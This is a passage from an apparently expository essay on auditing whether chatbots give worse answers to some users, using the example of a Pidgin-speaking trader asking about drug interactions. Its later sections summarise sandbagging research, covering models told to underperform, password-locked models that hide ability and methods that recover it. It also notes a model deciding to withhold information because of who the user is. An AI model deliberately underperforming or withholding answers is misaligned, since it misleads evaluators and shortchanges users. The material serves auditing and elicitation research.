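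It also needs many models. Maeda and Lu say that school tests need hundreds or even thousands of pupils per group for each question. If N independent models answer both versions of a question, and their chances of success are mostly between 20% and 80%, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is roughly √(10/N). The table shows how many models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, first for a single question at p < 0.05 and then with a Bonferroni correction for 187 questions.

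| Shift in difficulty | A 50% chance becomes | Models needed, one question | Models needed, 187 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 35% | 190 | 490 |
| 1.14 | 24% | 60 | 155 |

About 100 models are therefore enough for a rough search for very large shifts, but finding the shifts that school testers already call large takes several hundred. These are minimums, because related models count for less than independent ones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that data from AI tests often depart from the conditions of human testing.

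A simple formula is safer with this few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their 192 models in half and estimated separately for each half how sharply each question distinguished strong models from weak ones. On one test, the 25 questions that looked sharpest in the first half kept only 28% of that sharpness in the second. Mild statistical constraints on the estimates raised the figure to 68%. Dhar and colleagues found that sharpness barely carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10, compared with about 0.50 for difficulty.

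Asking one chatbot the same questions hundreds of times reduces noise but, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, does not add independent test-takers. It does allow a simpler comparison within that chatbot. An auditor can estimate the chatbot's chance of success on each question with the office in Leeds and with the stall in Warri, convert both to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), and subtract. With 100 tries per user and chances near 50%, the standard error of the difference on each question is about 0.28 log-odds units. The result applies only to that chatbot, but the method needs no anchors and can still detect a loss that is the same on every question.

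## Does the model know an answer that it fails to give in another language?

If a chatbot tells the accountant that ibuprofen and lisinopril can strain her kidneys, it knows this fact. If it leaves the warning out of a Pidgin answer, it may have failed while reading the question or writing the reply. Or its Pidgin answers may vary so much that only some include the warning. If it gets the fact wrong in every language, the simplest explanation is that it never learned the fact.

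Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) sorted models' knowledge this way in *INCLUDE-2.0*, using over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, originally written in 91 languages. Each question also comes in an English translation. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
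| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 47.0 |

Llama evidently knows a good deal that it can't use outside English, but the strongest models do better on questions in the original language than on English translations. Gemini's advantage reaches 12 points on local knowledge, such as traditional instruments, that English sources rarely cover. Translation may explain some of this advantage, since a translated question about the voting age may no longer make clear which country is meant.

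Lucky guesses can also make it look as if the model knows a fact in only one language. If a model knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses independently in each of two languages, it will be right in exactly one of them 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). An auditor should therefore ask such a question several times, with the options in a different order each time.

### Answers that scatter around the right one

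*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that most gaps between languages come from answers that vary between attempts. Its example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation whose Wikipedia article exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct year, 1992, in Hindi but often a wrong one in Hebrew. A hundred answers in each of several languages clustered around 1992. If the model could not retrieve the fact in Hebrew, its wrong answers could have been almost any year.

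In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a score z, and

P(answer) is proportional to exp(α × z)

where α is how strongly the model favours the highest score. In the source language, where the model learned the fact, α is large and the answers are stable. In another language, one of two things can happen. With probability π, the scores stay the same and only α falls, so the answers scatter but the right one remains the most likely. Otherwise the scores themselves change, and a wrong answer becomes the most likely. In these invented figures, α is a quarter as large in Hebrew as in Hindi.

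| Answer | Hindi | Hebrew, scattered answers | Hebrew, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 96% | 58% | 21% |
| 1991 | 2% | 21% | 21% |
| 1986 | 2% | 21% | 58% |

Piratla and colleagues use "bias" in the statistical sense, to mean systematic error, which is consistently in the same direction, rather than prejudice.

If we ask the question 100 times and take the most common answer, we will almost always get 1992 if the answers are scattered and 1986 if the error is systematic. Voting this way should therefore narrow the gap between the languages in the first case and widen it in the second.

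Piratla and colleagues took ten answers per question from five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. One set of questions came from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and the other consisted of multiple-choice questions that each mixed languages. As the researchers combined more answers to each question, the results in different languages grew steadily more alike. With all ten combined, about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and 95% of the multiple-choice ones showed no sign of systematic error. The gaps between languages were also smaller for questions that a model answered consistently in the source language.

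This is good evidence that scatter matters, but the percentages are shares of all questions, including those that the models answered well in every language, not just of the errors. If accuracy differed by 10 points between two languages, systematic errors on 5% of the questions could account for half of the gap. For the Wikipedia questions, the researchers also averaged the answers from eleven languages, so a systematic error in Hebrew could partly cancel a different one in Korean. They do report that the general trend held both for languages with more training text and for those with less.

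The largest gain, 12 points, came when the researchers put five translations of the question into the prompt and took a single answer instead of voting. The share of questions that DeepSeek got right in both the source language and the other language rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. The other four models gained 3.5 to 5.1 points. Extra translations may steady the answer, but they may also help the model understand the question. Translating the question into English raised DeepSeek's score about as much, to 36.2%, so the gain is weaker evidence for scatter than the voting results are.

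Models seem to have particular trouble with names. Keeping names in their original script recovered 60% to 70% of the loss in Gemini 2.0 models. That would not help the trader much, because he already writes "ibuprofen" and "lisinopril" the same way the accountant does.

An auditor can't tell from an average score alone whether a model sometimes fails on every question or always fails on some of them. Suppose 60% of the model's answers to Pidgin questions are good. If it has a 60% chance of getting each question right, a majority vote over 101 answers would be right about 98% of the time. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and always fails the rest, voting would change nothing. Asking many times without voting would leave the score at 60% in both cases.

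Setting the temperature to zero is not a safe substitute for voting. At zero, Gemini answered 1986 every time to the question about Kreeda Bharti, whereas its answers at the default setting were scattered and averaged 1991.7. An auditor who chose zero to get repeatable results would have recorded the same wrong answer each time.

### An answer lost in the last few layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. The model normally converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's numbers, which shows roughly what the model would have written if it had stopped there.

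Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, examined the intermediate layers of two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1. The models translated 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages (108 language pairs). For over 90% of the correct translations, a word with the same meaning had already appeared at an earlier layer in another language, often English. The models seem to find the meaning first and put it into the required language in the last few layers.

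The hypothesis is that this last step causes much of the poor writing in less common languages. Bafna and colleagues measured it as

share lost in translation = (right at an earlier layer − right at the end) / wrong at the end

If 75 words out of 100 are correct at some earlier layer but only 40 are correct at the end, then 35 of the 60 failures, or 58%, come from losing a correct answer in translation. This share was over half in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. For Llama translating from Spanish into Marathi, it was 91%.

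When Aya translated from Telugu, it mostly failed to understand the words, since only about 25% were right at any layer. The method may also overstate what a model knows for some language pairs. For example, a layer that merely copied the Spanish *gato* would count as right in a translation into Portuguese, where the word for cat is the same. But copying can't explain much of the result for Telugu, which has its own script, and 52% of Llama's failures from Telugu still occurred at the translation stage.

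Single words are very different from medical advice, and both models are small. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama lost less, but still a large share. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so the barrier is probably lower for Pidgin than for Marathi. An auditor could test this by having the model answer the trader's Pidgin questions in English. If the kidney warning appears, either the model understood him but lost the warning when writing in Pidgin, or it habitually answers more fully in English.

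A loss at this stage is still a competence gap, since writing in the user's language is part of the task, but training on more medical text would not fix it.

### Knowing a rule and stating it

A model can also have knowledge that it cannot report. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) illustrate this with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". We can check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, or ask it which word is likely to come next. A model that could report its probabilities perfectly would give the same result both ways.

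Hu and Levy tested six models, none newer than GPT-3.5, and found that the models' answers to questions did not reliably match the probabilities they assigned to words. Measuring the probabilities directly generally gave similar or better results than asking questions, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could count as its competence and its replies as its performance. Hu and Frank's later work on task demands builds on the same comparison.

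Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages. They used 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". They compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, then asked the models in chat which one was grammatical. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models got right after post-training. Guessing would give 50%.

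| Model | Direct probability | Stated judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Judged only by its chat answers, Llama would seem to know hardly any grammar in these languages. But for the 36 languages with the least text online, even accuracy measured directly from the models' probabilities averaged only about 63%, which suggests they had little hidden knowledge. The models probably never learned much grammar in those languages.

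Gemma 4 reverses the pattern, so direct probability is not always the better measure of competence. Its direct score fell from 85.6% before post-training to 76.1% after it, which Chen and Jumelet treat as lost grammatical ability. But its score on stated judgements fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%. The researchers scored the post-trained models in their chat format and the original ones on plain text, so some of the apparent loss may come from the difference in format.

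If the loss is partly real, post-training can create competence gaps as well as dispositions. Gemma 4 lost 8.0% of pairs in the seven languages with the most text and 25.4% in the languages with the least text. Across all the model families, pairs in the languages with the least text were more likely to be lost, even at the same level of confidence in the original model.

### Losses at every step of a sum

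Arithmetic is a useful comparison because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on the country. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 school problems in 15 languages and changed the names and numbers to make 30,000 versions. They asked models to work step by step, which let them check whether a model had picked out the right numbers and whether its intermediate results and final answer were correct.

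An increase of one standard deviation in the amount of text available in a language multiplied the odds of success by 1.38 for picking out the numbers, 1.57 for the intermediate results and 2.16 for the final answer. If the chance of success started at 50%, it would rise to 58%, 61% and 68% respectively. The effect was largest for the final answer, so misreading the problem is only part of the difficulty.

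The gap can grow with each step even if the later steps are no harder in Marathi than the earlier ones. If a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time in English and 90% in Marathi, it will solve 81% of the English problems and 66% of the Marathi ones.

Formatting failures also add to the gap. The models had to put the final answer in a box, and did so 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. Enevoldsen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they could not extract it, because they considered following the instruction part of the task. Larger models and models with reasoning switched on had smaller gaps between languages with more text and those with less.

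### How far do these findings conflict?

Piratla and colleagues describe answers that scatter, whereas Bafna and colleagues describe answers that are lost in the last few layers. Both accounts can be right, because the two groups tested different tasks, models and languages. The translation barrier can hardly explain the failure on the Kreeda Bharti question, since the answer is a year and digits need no translation. Scatter doesn't explain most of the failures in the word test either, because Bafna and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which should have produced the right word if the errors were only scatter.

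The disagreement about how much of the gap is systematic may be due to differences in the languages studied. Piratla and colleagues limit their claim to languages that are well represented in training, and many of the worst results in the word test came from languages that are not. Sampling each of Llama's Marathi translations a hundred times would help settle this by showing whether the right word often appears.

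Other work suggests that recall is a large part of the problem. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding by Calderon and colleagues that models have more trouble retrieving facts than storing them. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that models working through other languages recall facts that they don't give in response to ordinary questions, even facts that Wikipedia covers in the language of the question. But recall can't be the whole explanation, because in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), all five models showed a gap between languages even when researchers gave them the text they needed.

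Simple tests can separate the explanations for a particular question, provided the auditor repeats them often enough to rule out luck.

| Test | Fact never learned | Fact lost in reading or writing | Unstable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in the model's best language for the fact | Wrong | Right | Mostly right |
| Vote over many answers in the weaker language | Wrong | Usually wrong | Right |
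| Ask in the weaker language but allow an English answer | Wrong | Right if writing was the problem | May improve |

### Can a language trigger a disposition?

A model can write fluently in two languages and still answer some questions differently in each. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, the figure was no different from chance on questions that weren't about China, so the Chinese answers were not warmer about everything. The 75.3% doesn't measure how large the differences were.

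The researchers trace the effect to the models' training text. In a large open collection of such text, 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Fortune (2026) lists Claude and GPT models among those that could reproduce distinctive phrases from this material.

The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional state-coordinated news. With as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the original model called China an autocratic country, while the retrained one called it democratic. They warn that recently added documents have an unusually strong influence,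 so the experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers but does not measure how much it shifted those of commercial models.

Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments with tighter media control when answering in the country's own language than in English. A rerun with GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. This is only a correlation, but together with the retraining experiment it makes source text a convincing explanation. The documents added in that experiment were news, not conversations, so the model did not need to learn anything about how to treat Chinese users.

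However, a question in Chinese both leads the model to draw on Chinese text and suggests that the person asking is Chinese. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the text constant by giving eight models the same two Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in another language, and changing only the language of the question. When just one article contained the answer, the commercial models generally found it whichever language the question was in. When the articles contradicted each other, all eight tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, agreement with the non-English article was 55.7 percentage points higher when the question was in that article's language.

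The models could evidently read both articles, so the gap looks like a fairly strong learned disposition rather than a lack of ability. A small amount of further training on the right answers cut it from about 60 points to under 2 in three open models. Still, the models may have learned to treat a document in the user's language as more relevant, without drawing any conclusion about the user.

Stating the user's identity explicitly would test that more directly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models' survey answers moved towards those of Chinese people when the questions were in Chinese, and also when the models were told that they were from China. But the second test gave a nationality to the model rather than to the user. Language also does not always have a large effect. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences after translating its prompts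 into Russian, French and Chinese.

To test whether a model draws on different text in each language or adjusts to the speaker, an auditor could vary the language and the user's stated origin independently. The auditor would ask the same question about China in English and in Chinese, once with a line saying that the user is from Chengdu and once with a line saying that the user is from Chicago. If only the language matters, the model is probably drawing on different text. If the line about Chengdu also makes the English answers more favourable, the model is adjusting to the person. The auditor needs all four combinations because the effect of language may depend on the user's stated origin. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen 2.5's answers did not clearly shift between languages by default, but did when it had to answer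 as a supporter of certain Argentine political movements.

Even if the speaker's identity doesn't matter, the Chinese answers could still reflect a learned disposition. The model can state criticisms of the government in English. If it can also state them in Chinese when asked what critics think, then its more favourable default answers in Chinese come from a disposition rather than a lack of ability, and Chinese speakers get a different service as a result. If it can't, the difference is a competence gap.

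The corresponding test for the trader is a question in Pidgin with a line saying that the writer is a pharmacist from Leeds. If the answer is as vague as before, the model's assumptions about the trader are probably not the main cause. The model may handle Pidgin poorly, or the Pidgin text it was trained on may rarely mention drug interactions.

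## Can training or inspection reveal ability that was not used?

If the model's answers to the trader stay vague however the auditor changes the prompt, the model may lack the ability to help him, or it may have the ability and not use it. Clinicians face a similar problem with patients who may be faking a poor memory, perhaps to win compensation. They sometimes look for test scores too low to come from an honest attempt.

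*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. Someone who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, but the suspect chose the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. The chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, so he could evidently tell which set was worth more.

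The same reasoning works with more options. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply it to hearing tests. If someone guesses on n questions with a options each, the probability of exactly k right answers is

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × (1/a)^k × (1 − 1/a)^(n − k)

On a test of 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, and the probability of getting 12 or fewer is about 0.001. A person who gets only 12 right is therefore almost certainly not guessing, and to avoid the right answers so often, they must have some information about which ones are right.

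That information need not be conscious knowledge. Steffens and colleagues point out that systematic errors, including equipment faults, can also push scores below chance. A language model that had learned common misconceptions as facts would score below chance on questions about them, even if it had no hidden ability to answer them correctly.

The test also misses many people who are feigning. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that it clears about 95% of people with a genuine impairment but catches only 40% to 60% of those feigning one. Nearly half of feigners mix right and wrong answers to look as if they are guessing.

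In *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, Bigler (2014) considers a score below chance the only statistical proof of intent. Scores well above chance but below a test's pass mark are much harder to interpret, and in some studies up to 20% of patients with brain injuries had such scores. One man with frontal lobe damage scored 78% on a test with a pass mark of 85%. He may not have been feigning, since apathy caused by the injury could also explain his score.

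### Why unequal service rarely falls below chance

Most gaps between users of a language model are in this middle range, where scores are lower but still above chance. Even for the less educated Iranian user, Claude scored 69.3% on science questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing. On 100 questions with four options, only a score of 17 or lower is significantly below chance (p < 0.05), so a model that knew every answer would have to give at least 83 wrong ones to score that low. A disposition to answer a quarter of the questions wrongly would leave its score at 75%. Testing for below-chance scores also requires questions with fixed options, so it can't be applied to refusals or vague two-line replies.

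Even telling a model to do badly may not push its score below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models 2,000 exam questions in four subjects, with ten options each, and told them to underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely did not follow the instruction. When Cacioli instead told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%, which shows that they could avoid right answers.

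The third model, Llama 3 8B, did score lower when told to underperform, but mainly because it favoured options in the middle of the list. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), moved the answers to different positions. Llama chose option E about half the time with either ordering. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If an auditor had put every right answer at A, Llama would have scored well below chance without avoiding answers because they were right, so auditors should vary the positions. Llama also still used some of what it knew, since choosing E half the time regardless of the question would have given only about 50% accuracy when the right answer was at E, not 72.1%.

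### Restoring an ability with a few examples

A more promising test is to train the model briefly on good answers for the group it serves badly. If a few examples restore its performance, it probably had the ability already, because so few examples can't teach much.

To find out how well training reveals unused ability, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then trained these models further without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

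For tasks that needed long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the unused ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that the right choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits of information, whereas a full answer shows the model what to do at every step. This is encouraging for the trader's case, because a pharmacist could write a few full answers fairly quickly.

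The hidden ability often returned even when the demonstrations covered only one type of problem. For example, training on one category of maths problem restored performance on the others. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations but could score the models' own answers, rewarding the better answers often worked too, though it worked poorly when the initial answers were so bad that there was almost nothing to reward.

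Perez and colleagues found that models gave worse answers to users who seemed uneducated. Greenblatt and colleagues mention this as a natural example of an unused ability, but they did not test user groups. They warn that natural cases may be harder, because a real disposition may depend on context in more complicated ways than a simple trigger like a password. They had also trained most of their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring back.

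In a separate experiment, very small models that had underperformed from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to correct this as models that had learned to underperform later. A disposition from pretraining might therefore be harder to undo than one from post-training, though these models only applied simple functions to short strings of digits.

More recent results also show that training can fail to recover an ability that a model certainly has. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues compared several methods on two Mistral models that other researchers had trained to hide an ability. Further training raised the models' average accuracy to only 18% to 39%, depending on the model and the type of training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt,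 without further training, gave 51% and 58%. Training worked much better on models that had only been told to underperform. For example, it raised a larger Mistral model's exam score from about 24% to 68%.

The failures may partly reflect the use of multiple-choice questions, which needed hundreds of examples in 2024. The results also varied considerably between repeated training runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) reported the opposite pattern in eleven models, with further training and an edit to the models' internal activity each recovering nearly all of the hidden accuracy. An auditor should therefore try several methods, repeat the training runs, and take the best reliable score as the estimate of Q*.

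### Teaching or uncovering?

Training can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching the model an ability it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with an unused ability and a model without that ability can score the same before training, and that both can improve with more data. But the model with the unused ability may need very little data to improve. The invented figures below show the share of good answers the trader gets from two models.

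| Training examples | Ability present but unused | Ability missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 84% | 61% |
| 100 | 88% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 85% |

After 10,000 examples, the two models look much the same, and an auditor who tested them only then could mistake an ability taught by the training for one the model already had. The results after 10 examples are far more informative.

The content of the examples matters as much as their number. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. It could ask for a professional translation from French, but not include a French dictionary. The same standard suits training examples, since ten Pidgin questions about ibuprofen with full answers could simply teach the model the warning about the kidneys.

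It would be better to train the model on full answers about tax and tenancy, and then test it on medicines, using Pidgin words that did not appear in the training examples. If the kidney warning returns, the model cannot have learned the pharmacology or the vocabulary from those examples. It would be even better to write the training examples entirely in English. If learning to answer a trader fully in English also improved the answers to his Pidgin questions, the model must have understood more Pidgin than its earlier answers suggested.

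Training on imperfect examples can also reveal hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some of their models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The trained models became more accurate than Llama 7B, though they often fell well short of their full hidden ability. They cannot have copied the extra accuracy from Llama 7B, so it probably came from ability they already had. An auditor who cannot find enough Pidgin-speaking pharmacists could train a model on a weaker chatbot's answers and check whether it becomes more accurate than that chatbot.

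### Does the model represent who is asking?

Inspection means looking for the cause inside the model. If a learned disposition depends on the user's apparent status, the model's internal activity must differ between the trader and the accountant. Researchers often look for such differences with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute, such as the user's gender, from that activity.

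A probe can identify a user's attributes even if the model has not. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B that identified a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers given only the users' words did almost as well, at 91% to 98%. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, and their wording revealed the attribute. The probes' accuracy therefore cannot establish whether Llama had formed a picture of the user.

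In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) trained probes on short introductions in which users either stated an attribute or gave no information about it. They then ran the probes on conversations in which users never said who they were but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a group. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

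The probe may have detected the topic rather than an assumption about the person, since a model can associate miso soup with Asia without concluding anything about who eats it. The models' answers are better evidence of such an assumption. After one such conversation, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when users asked directly about their own age, gender, race or status, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. An auditor who asked the chatbot what it had assumed about the trader would probably learn very little.

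A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that probes are nearly perfect when every text contains an explicit demographic marker and much weaker when few do. Suppose that 30% of texts contain a clear marker and the rest contain no clue. If we pick one text from each of two groups, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither has a marker, in which case the probe can only guess which group each text came from. Even an excellent probe will then be right about 75.5% of the time overall (1 − 0.49/2). With a small sample, a weaker probe may look no better than chance. An auditor who finds no sign of the trader's status in everyday messages should therefore check that the test was large enough to detect one.

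### Changing the representation

A model may represent the user's status without using it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the representation and seeing whether the answer changes. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this by adding numbers taken from their probes to the model's internal activity. This worked well when a user had stated one identity but discussed topics stereotypically linked to another. After the change, the models treated the stated group as the most likely one in over 77% of these conversations, and in all of them for many groups.

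However, pushing the models towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is a serious limitation for an audit, which would ideally remove the assumption about the trader without adding another. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured only which groups the answers mentioned, not how good the answers were. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) has since extended this reading and steering to 13 user attributes in three open models.

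The clearest evidence that such a change can remove unequal treatment comes from a study of hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job candidates. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When realistic details were added, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

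For four open models, Karvonen and Marks then found the direction in the internal numbers that separated two groups, such as Black and White people, and moved every candidate to the midpoint. In simplified form, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

where v is the list of internal numbers for a token, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the token's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If prompts about an office had an average position of 3 and prompts about a market stall had one of −5, the midpoint would be −1. The edit would move both kinds of prompt to −1 and leave everything unrelated to that direction as it was.

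The edit cut the differences to under 2.5 points. Two of the models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points, so it did little damage to their other abilities. Karvonen and Marks found the directions using names and explicit statements of race and gender, but the edit also worked when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. This suggests the directions captured something more general than particular words.

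These were job candidates rather than users, but the same edit could answer two questions about the trader. The first is whether the line about the stall in the English matched-user test triggers a disposition or merely distracts the model. If moving both users to the midpoint restores the trader's kidney warnings, and an equally large edit in a random direction does not, distraction becomes a poor explanation. The second is whether the model has ability in Pidgin that it does not use. To test this, the auditor could apply the edit to the trader's Pidgin questions, using a direction found only from English prompts about social status. The edit adds no knowledge of Pidgin, so new knowledge could not explain any improvement. If nothing improved, the model might lack the ability, or it might represent status differently in Pidgin.

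Reading the model's reasoning is easier but can miss the cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its reasoning never mentioned either. In Cahyono's test, DeepSeek's reasoning often included a decision to leave out information because of the user. Reasoning that mentions the user is useful evidence, but its absence does not show that the model treats users equally.

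### Before and after post-training

Another way to look for the cause is to compare versions of the same model from different stages of training, which a few developers publish. The open OLMo models, for example, are available after pretraining and after each of three post-training stages. In those stages, the model learns first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from tasks with checkable solutions.

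*Monocultural Biases* (2026) used these versions to study hiring decisions. Age bias grew significantly when the model learned from example answers and hardly changed afterwards. The same stage made the model's decisions depend more on candidates' qualifications. The model apparently became better at judging candidates while treating them less equally, so an overall score could have hidden the increase in bias.

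Other biases develop differently during training. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the total share of biased results from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model roughly doubled to 35.8% when the model was trained on example answers, then rose to 46.2% and 51.5% in the later stages. But one component of the bias stayed close to its level after pretraining throughout. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that reasoning errors like those psychologists study in people depended mainly on a model's pretraining, even when researchers swapped instruction data between models.

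Pretraining and post-training can also affect the same behaviour. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that post-training made a model more likely to assume that a worker was a woman, whatever the occupation, while stereotypes about particular occupations remained from pretraining. In the example answers, words referring to women outnumbered those referring to men by only 7.7%, which is too little to explain the change, so inspecting the training data alone would not have been enough to predict it.

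None of these studies measured whether different users got equally good answers, but an auditor could use the same comparison for the trader. Suppose that, before post-training, the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a tempting wrong one for 85% of medical questions, whether in English or Pidgin. After post-training, it does so for 90% in English and 60% in Pidgin. The model therefore had the necessary Pidgin after pretraining. Post-training may have taught it to treat Pidgin speakers differently, or it may have damaged the ability itself, as Chen and Jumelet's results for Gemma 4 suggest can happen. Brief training on English examples would help to separate these explanations, because it could reverse a learned difference in treatment but would be unlikely to restore lost Pidgin.

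A gap that exists before post-training is harder to interpret, because pretraining can create dispositions as well as competence gaps. The auditor also has to use the same format to test the model before and after post-training, because a model without post-training may continue a question instead of answering it. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer can make this comparison, because outsiders have no access to the earlier versions.

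## How much does a dissociation prove?

Most of the methods so far rely on dissociations, in which a change in conditions affects one measure more than another. Researchers take this as a sign that the two measures have separate causes. In the weapon task, for example, a response deadline lowered people's control but did not change the stereotype estimate. Similarly, new system prompts changed models' refusal thresholds more than their sensitivity. The inference to separate causes is weaker than it looks, and how weak depends on the kind of dissociation.

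Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, define single and double dissociations by comparing scores on two tasks under two conditions. In a single dissociation, changing the condition changes the score on one task but not the other. In a double dissociation, it raises one score and lowers the other. The invented figures below show the share of good answers the accountant and the trader get on two topics.

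| Topic | Accountant | Trader, single dissociation | Trader, double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for market stalls | 85% | 85% | 95% |
| Drug interactions | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The trader's single dissociation could come from a general weakness rather than a problem specific to medicines, because a general weakness can produce nearly the same pattern if one task is much easier than the other. If the Rasch formula holds and the model's ability is 1.5 units lower in Pidgin for everything, its success on an easy task, such as naming a common painkiller, might fall from 99.3% to 97.1%. Its success on drug interactions might fall from 73% to 38%. With 100 answers per user, the 2-point drop would usually be too small to detect, and the auditor would report that Pidgin affects only drug interactions.

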